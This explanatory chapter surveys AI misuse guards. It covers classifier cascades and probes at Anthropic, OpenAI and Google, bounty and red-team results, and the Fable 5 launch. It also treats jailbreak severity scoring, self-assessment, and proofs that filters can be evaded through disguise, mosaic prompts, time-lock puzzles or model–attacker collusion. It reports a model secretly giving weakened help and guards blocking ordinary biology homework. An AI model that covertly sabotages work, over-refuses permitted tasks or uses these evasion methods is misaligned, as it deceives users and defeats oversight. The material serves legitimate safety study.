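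The bounty also missed some attacks. No participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The low count in the table therefore reflects how hard the system was for the bounty's participants to break, and better-equipped attackers could do more. When Anthropic published its results, the final system had been through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming and nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

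Anthropic's summary describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper as the baseline. The drop is 32% when measured from the old design in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about 120 to 140 more exchanges per million than the two systems before it. These rates also come from different periods and models. The summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged, which would include any real attacks.

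### OpenAI's two-tier filter

OpenAI had put a two-stage guard into a product six months earlier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, describes how it works:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a text is about biology. If so, it escalates the text.
2. A reasoning model decides whether the text belongs to one of the categories in OpenAI's list of biological threats, and so whether the user may see it.

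The filter checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. The list separates help with weapons, for which OpenAI sees hardly any legitimate use, from "dual use" biology, which could help either a vaccine developer or an attacker. The filter blocks help with weapons and the riskier kinds of dual-use help, but allows general explanations.

The first stage of Anthropic's guard checks for signs of harm, while the first stage of OpenAI's checks whether the text is about a particular subject. A subject is easier to recognise than an intention, and a question about growing a virus is about biology however innocent it sounds. But a subject filter sends even harmless biology homework to the second stage, which uses more compute. An attacker might also get past the subject filter by making the text appear to be about something else.

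OpenAI chose the first threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related text in a sample that resembled real traffic. The classifier's recall was 96.0% and its precision was 73.7%. The reasoning model's recall was 83.8% and its precision was 64.7%, but it was tested on a deliberately hard set that included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. If the first stage also caught 96% of such cases, the two stages together would catch about 80%. OpenAI should expect a much higher rate on ordinary harmful requests. OpenAI acknowledges that it preferred recall to precision and that the filter will sometimes block safe uses.

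The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of the agent and had access to the reasoning model's chains of thought and the text of OpenAI's policy. Over four rounds, it found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched all of them. OpenAI also mentions a leak that scanning the final answer can't prevent, because disallowed information could appear briefly in the agent's visible work, such as a summary of its reasoning, before the filter blocked the answer.

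In August 2025, OpenAI extended the filter to GPT-5's reasoning models, including for outside developers using the API. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI may withhold the whole output from flagged users until the check is complete. In other cases, it may run the check while the model writes and interrupt the answer. This mixed approach suits streaming guards, and the delay falls on the people most likely to misuse the model.

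Nineteen red-teamers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. On another platform, people made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful ones. OpenAI examined 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't really harmful. These results are encouraging, but they again cover only existing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was patching when it published the card. OpenAI says developing that attack would have triggered enough flags to get an ordinary account banned.

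OpenAI's design has since moved closer to Anthropic's. The company added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that in higher-risk uses of that later model, if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the software pauses the stream while a second check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore delays the answer only briefly.

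The subject filter now uses both activations and text for all conversations, and either can escalate a message to the second stage. This should make the subject harder to disguise, but it also gives the second stage more messages to review. The second stage, a model trained to reason about safety rules, makes the decision. OpenAI doesn't describe a combined score like Anthropic's, so a high probe score apparently can't override that decision.

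SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%, so Astra refused more requests of both kinds. The results don't separate the filter's contribution from that of the model's own training.

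### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published work on probes in the same month as Anthropic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only the user's input, not the model's answer. They found that a probe trained on short texts can fail badly on long ones, a problem that matters for any probe.

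The simplest probe averages its logits over the whole prompt. If 100 harmful tokens with a logit of 5 appear among 900,000 with a logit of −2, the average is about −1.999, so the harmful part has almost no effect. Taking the highest moving average instead finds the harmful part, but false alarms become more likely as a harmless prompt gets longer.

Kramár and colleagues' solution slides a ten-token window along the text. Within each window, the probe takes a weighted average, with learned weights that favor the most informative tokens. The score is the highest average from any window. The table compares this design with simpler ones and with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge the prompt. Most of the long prompts had more than 900,000 tokens. The last column covers attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

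| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Learned weights in a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The second row is the closest to how Anthropic's probe is used, since a streaming guard that acts whenever its moving average crosses a threshold in effect responds to the highest value of that average. That version also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and learns from smoothed logits with a different loss, so these error rates don't carry over to it. But Anthropic cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when it tested its probe on old attacks, so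 that test doesn't show how the probe handles very long texts.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost. The new design did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about security. Because these weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, a single miss can count for more than a single false positive despite its lower weight. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, one miss would count about 1,000 times as much as one false positive on ordinary traffic. The weights give security professionals less protection from false positives than other users, which the researchers defend as acceptable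 if such errors are only occasional.

Google's cascade has two thresholds for the probe's score. The guard allows prompts below the lower threshold, immediately flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. Anthropic's system never refuses on the probe's score alone, so its second stage examines the most suspicious exchanges, while Google's examines the most uncertain ones. Google's approach saves computation when attacks are obvious, but the language model can't correct a probe that is confident and wrong.

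Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the cost savings are more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has used these findings in probes that now run in its Gemini products.

Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. The chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used a list of known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of the ones rewritten as stories. Anthropic's red-teaming results look far better, but the two tests measure different things. Google counted single prompts that its probe missed. To succeed in Anthropic's test, red-teamers needed one method that got detailed answers to at least six questions about weapons past a guard that could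 also read the answers.

A probe also works only for the model whose activations it was trained on. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) likewise applies one fixed policy on cyberattacks to one model. Extending the method to biological weapons would require new training data, a new policy and new tests.

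## A deliberately strict threshold: Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a guard it had deliberately made strict enough to flag many harmless requests. Anthropic had previously withheld models of this strength, which it calls Mythos-class, from the general public because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5 to everyone with all the safeguards on, and offered the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards off, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

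The guard is a set of classifiers separate from the model. According to Anthropic, they detect requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice.

A wrong flag therefore gives the user a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. That mistake does less harm, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost rule. But fallback prevents harm only if the weaker model can't do the harmful task or refuses to. It works best for abilities that only Fable 5 has. For anything Opus 4.8 can also do, Anthropic still depends on that model's own training and safeguards.

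The biology and chemistry classifier was the broadest. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, but the company was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 fell back on most requests about biology or chemistry.

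### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the strict threshold by placing requests on a line from harmless to harmful. Anthropic sets the guard's boundary closer to the harmless end than the point where requests start to look suspicious, so the guard also flags requests that are probably fine but have a small chance of being harmful. The distance between the two points is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

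A margin reduces misses and also makes weak jailbreaks less useful. Suppose dangerous requests score at least 0.6, and a disguise can lower any score by 0.2. A dangerous request that normally scores 0.6 then scores 0.4, so it gets past a guard with a threshold of 0.5 but is still flagged by one with a threshold of 0.3. At the lower threshold, the disguise works only on requests that normally score between 0.3 and 0.5, which are probably harmless anyway. However, the guard also flags those requests when ordinary users make them undisguised.

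The margin doesn't help against a disguise that lowers scores by 0.4, or against a kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Anthropic later published the four categories into which it sorts cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
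| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, although the margin catches a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, reading logs, teaching | Allow it |

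Security professionals write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw matters. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either. If a professional tester and a criminal type the same request, they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Anthropic therefore vets people separately and gives those who pass a version with fewer restrictions.

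The line between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other companies' models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the high-risk category, and it moves to the low-risk category once widely available models can find it too. The cybersecurity classifiers do not cover web scraping, cheating in games, or fraud that doesn't involve malware, although other classifiers cover some of these.

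### How the guard did in early tests

Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

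Single requests are an easy test for a guard, because a serious attacker can use a long conversation and learn from each failure. In an internal test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns and let it rewind the conversation whenever the guard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

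A researcher soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers work independently of the model's refusals and stay on when someone gets past them. By Anthropic's definition, a real jailbreak would also have to get past the classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

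### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, which worked quite differently. Its system card, a 319-page safety document, revealed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train large AI models. The user would get no notice and no fallback. Willison (2026) quotes the methods that the card lists:

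- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that changes only a small number of weights

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, attributes the restriction to concern about speeding up AI development in general. Anthropic also argued that enforcing the rule in software avoids helping the people most willing to break its terms of use. In *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Understanding AI suspected that Anthropic was more specifically worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

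Anthropic gave its reason for hiding the safeguard a little later, in a statement that Willison reproduces. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

This argument has some merit. An attacker who sees every flag can reword a request until the notices stop. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell whether a poor answer means the attempt failed or the model is bad at the task. A filter that reveals less to attackers therefore needs a smaller safety margin.

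But honest users are in the same position. Someone who gets a false positive can't report it, rephrase the request or switch to another model, and may spend days building on a bad answer. Anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning also has a reason to suspect sabotage, even if the safeguard didn't cause it. Outsiders can't check the estimate of 0.03% either, because there are no visible flags to count.

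People objected quickly, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, said that people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

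Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and API developers would get a reason for each refusal. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. That fits the company's original argument, since a safeguard that people can probe has to cover a wider range of requests.

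The reversal addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change and wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

On June 12, two days after the reversal, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

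According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had only got into the safety margin.

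The comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little they could not already get. It doesn't show whether the same technique could have found harder flaws. The exploit code also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the incident as routine defensive work, because Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which the classifiers are supposed to block. By those rules, the classifiers missed something they should have blocked, even if the consequences were slight.

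Anthropic trained a new classifier that targets the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also described the blocked technique as the one that prompted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

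The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to new methods. The repair also widened the margin in programming, where Fable 5 has most of its paying users. This was a sensible way to get the model back online, but it meant blocking more work that Anthropic considered low-risk.

### What the false alarms cost

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the company's previous guard flagged in a trial on real conversations. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, or about five times the earlier rate. Some increase was inevitable, because the earlier guard screened only for help with weapons of mass destruction.

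An average over all users also hides how much the flag rate varies between them. A biology student might be flagged on most requests and a novelist on none. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test that a pseudonymous developer ran in June, shows this variation. The developer gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

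| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's guard |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions asked how natural selection would act on a population of giraffes. With only fifteen questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology would come up by chance about one time in ten. But the results do show that the guard was responding to biology as a subject, as Anthropic intended for the launch. The computer security questions probably passed because they tested knowledge, which Anthropic classes as benign.

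The developer ran the test through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where the blocked questions produced an error instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. When several AI agents work together, one such error can stop the whole job, so a false positive was much worse for this developer than a slightly weaker answer would have been.

Users also triggered the cybersecurity classifier by accident. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes an ordinary conversation about debugging that the classifier flagged and sent to Opus. The user opened a new chat, explained what had happened and had the same conversation with Fable 5 without trouble. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of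 biology questions that caused a fallback was "sometimes comically" broad.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a cleaner estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version of Mythos, 5.1, scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by about five points, even though Opus models completed the flagged tasks.

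How the tester handles a flag can also distort comparisons between versions. On AutomationBench, a test of office work, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5 got a zero on every task the guard flagged, while Opus took over the flagged tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent improvement may come from this change in the rules.

### Fewer flags, partly by allowing more

Anthropic has narrowed the guard three times since July.

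| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

For the August change, Anthropic retrained the classifier rather than simply raising the threshold. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and produced new training data from the revised rules. After retraining, it checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests and dual-use research.

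Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still caused a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic defends this with examples of how hard it is to separate good uses from bad ones. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

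The changes to the cybersecurity guard are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that part of the 60% reduction in September came from letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities. Under the scheme it had published in the summer, Anthropic would block the model from finding flaws that no other model could find. A guard raises fewer flags when its operator permits more, so that part of the reduction doesn't mean the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

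The decision also partly reversed the June fix. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block this. Two months later, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to do that kind of work, though not to write exploits. Requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs for flaws also still go to an Opus model.

The threshold remained strict compared with those of other models. In its safety documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because the model's cyber abilities had grown. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

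Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% with Fable 5.2, and biology blocks by about 40%. If both cybersecurity reductions applied to the same traffic, about 16 flags would remain for every 100 before September. The traffic was not quite the same, since the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November one also covers Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork tool. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Robustness matters most here, because fewer flags are an improvement only if the guard doesn't miss more attacks.

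Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* sets out the current rules. Requests flagged for cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. Most Claude applications do this automatically, but developers who use the API have to configure the fallback themselves. People whose legitimate work is affected can apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or the life sciences, to get access to Mythos 5.2 or to other models with adjusted safeguards.

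### A scale for jailbreaks

The June suspension showed that companies and governments had no agreed way of judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

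- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scorer adds these up to get a provisional level. People can then raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

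Adding scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication of the risk, because adding points is then the same as multiplying risks. But the product should be zero when an attacker gains nothing, while a sum would still count points for breadth and ease. Scoring therefore stops if capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

This makes capability gain by far the most important judgement, and that gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

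Amazon's technique would probably also score zero if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right and cover everything the technique can do. A finding that led to two models being taken offline for nearly three weeks would then count as informational. Supporters of the scale can take this as a reason to adopt it. A sceptic could point out that Anthropic both makes the model and ran the tests that found zero gain, which is a good reason for someone else to do the scoring. The scale is still an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism.

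It would also guide how fast a company responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has a programme where researchers can submit their findings.

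### Asking the model afterwards

Some misuse is hard to recognise in time to block it. An attacker may spread the work over many requests that each look innocent, so Anthropic by default keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days and looks for patterns in it. Anthropic also has Claude assess each of its own conversations just after answering, a method that *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) described in October.

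The software adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation that asks Claude to reflect on its safety. Claude replies with a compact assessment, which states

1. whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request;
2. what kind of harm it involves;
3. how urgently a person should review it;
4. whether Claude refused;
5. what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the software has kept the results, so only the instruction and a few words of output are new. The method should also get better with each new model, since the judge is as capable as the model that wrote the answer. Most guards are smaller than the model they protect and can miss things that the larger model is able to detect.

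At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic has used self-assessment since June. Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve the other classifiers.

A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for refusing requests. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 10,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. This matters much less when the flags are used to choose which conversations to examine more closely, particularly as the priority scores can put the worst cases first.

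The comparison also uses the stronger classifier's verdicts as the ground truth. A conversation that both methods miss doesn't count against either, and one that only self-assessment catches counts as a false positive. The reported discoveries suggest that self-assessment does catch things the classifier misses.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the most obvious objection, which is that a model that a jailbreak has already led to help must then judge its own response with the same conversation in its context. A separate classifier may be worse at interpreting the conversation, but the attacker hasn't spent the whole conversation manipulating it. O'Shei expects that, in practice, developers will combine self-checks with controls the model can't override.

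A model can produce a harmful answer and still recognise it as harmful when asked, which partly answers the objection. Zhao and colleagues relied on this when they checked answers that the model was still writing. But an attacker who knows about the question can prepare the model for it, and the published rates don't measure how well self-assessment works against such an attacker. Anthropic uses self-assessment in addition to its classifiers, so the attacker would still have to get past those.

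All of these layers work only if the software runs them. From May 2025 to April 2026, before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors could not screen out even low-level threats. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that a later review would have needed.

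## What can be proved about output filters

All the guards described so far miss some harmful text, even when they run on every exchange. Two groups of researchers have proved that developers cannot eliminate every miss through changes such as adding training data, lowering the threshold or putting in another layer. Their proofs rest on assumptions that describe some guards much better than others.

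### Judging what a program does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter by the set of texts it permits. The filter passes on permitted texts unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

The provider can define the set of allowed outputs by form or by meaning. A computer can always check a rule about form, such as "contains no word from this list", which is why MemFree can guarantee that stored strings never appear. Most of Glukhov and colleagues' paper concerns rules about meaning, such as "does not explain how to commit tax fraud".

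They begin with programs, because many models write code and a provider may want to block code that behaves like a virus. Rice's theorem, from 1953, says that no procedure can take any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property. (The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.)

Suppose a perfect filter could tell whether any program will ever delete the user's files. For any program Q that leaves the files alone, we could write a new program that runs Q and then deletes them. The new program deletes the files exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the filter to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect filter can't exist.

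This limits real filters less than it might seem to. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas real computers have finite memory. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't verify as harmless would stop all the harmful ones, along with many harmless ones. The guards in earlier sections also look mostly for things that aren't programs, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, which a chemist can recognise by reading it.

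### A meaning that depends on the reader

Glukhov and colleagues' next argument holds for texts of limited length, so it doesn't need an idealised computer. It has two premises:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer if the user describes it.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the recipient can turn back into the original.

The second premise is reasonable for a rule about meaning. Bomb instructions translated into Finnish are just as dangerous to someone who reads Finnish.

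Suppose only four texts are possible, and the provider permits A and B but forbids C and D. A reversible transformation swaps A with C and B with D. If a user knows how to turn A back into C, A must be forbidden too, and the same applies to B. The filter can't detect whether the user knows this, so it must forbid all four texts or permit all four. The proof for any number of texts works the same way.

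The proof's weak point is that it forbids any text that some conceivable user could turn into something harmful. A rule that turns one particular cake recipe into a weapon recipe, for example, would have to contain most of the weapon recipe, so anyone who had that rule wouldn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker has to choose a transformation without knowing the answer in advance, and that models may apply the transformation badly. The second limit is shrinking, since stronger models lose less of their ability when working with disguised text.

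### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

Rules about form can also fail, because a user can combine permitted answers. A filter might forbid a private person's address but allow the street name in one conversation and the house number in another. Glukhov and colleagues call this attack a mosaic prompt. Their main example is malware assembled from functions that are each ordinary code. They also note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, where several robots each do an innocent part of a poisoning.

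In such a case, the filter classifies every text correctly by the provider's rules, so neither a better classifier nor a different threshold would help.

Two permitted answers are enough to convey any text, because each choice between them carries one bit of information. At eight bits per character, though, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 answers, which the provider would almost certainly notice. A provider could rule out mosaics by approving every possible question and answer in advance and checking all their combinations, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and the checking could be infeasible.

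More realistic mosaics require the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. An expert who lacks a few pieces may know this, but a novice usually won't. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this may not hold for a model connected to outside tools, because a tool may combine the pieces itself.

### A request that takes time to open

Ball, Gluch and colleagues use cryptography to prove a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), at a machine-learning conference.

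The proofs rely on time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle hides a message in a way that is quick to set up but takes a set number of computing steps to open. The steps have to happen one after another, so extra processors don't help.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about filters that read the user's prompt. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, can't read the model's internals, and lets through nearly all harmless prompts. It also assumes that there are many different harmless prompts. Under these conditions, there is a model, and a way of writing prompts for it, that defeats every such filter.

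The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises it as a harmless prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and does what the request says, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the disguised prompt from a harmless one. If the filter blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it therefore also blocks only about 1% of the disguised ones.

The puzzle determines how much faster the filter has to be. If opening the puzzle takes t steps, the proof typically covers filters that take up to t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.9, the proof covers filters that take up to about 63 billion steps, a sixteenth of t. If ε is 0.5, it covers only filters that take up to a million. Ball and colleagues note that real guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect, citing Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters. But the theorem doesn't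 show that a guard half as powerful as its model must fail.

### Harm that only the world can measure

The theorem on output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It depends on Ball and colleagues' assumption that neither the filter nor the model can consult the measure of harm. They think of this measure as the world itself, where the damage from an answer may appear only later. For example, a complicated business plan might cut costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer.

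In the proof, the model's answer contains a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter has time to solve, so the filter can't distinguish the answer from a harmless one. The measure of harm can still depend on the puzzle's solution, because the measure is a mathematical function that nobody has to be able to compute in practice.

The theorem describes misuse poorly because the time needed to open the puzzle grows exponentially with the model's running time, so the person who received the answer couldn't open it either. In their conclusion, Ball and colleagues give a more practical condition, that an output filter fails if it has less computing power than whoever uses the output. This is common, since a chat service may have a second to judge an answer that its user can study for a week.

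Giving the filter more computing power also doesn't solve the problem if the model is working with the attacker. The 2025 version proves that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter can pick out the harmful prompts with any feasible amount of computation. Both versions also cover filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, and link the limits of these filters to watermarks that survive editing.

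### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

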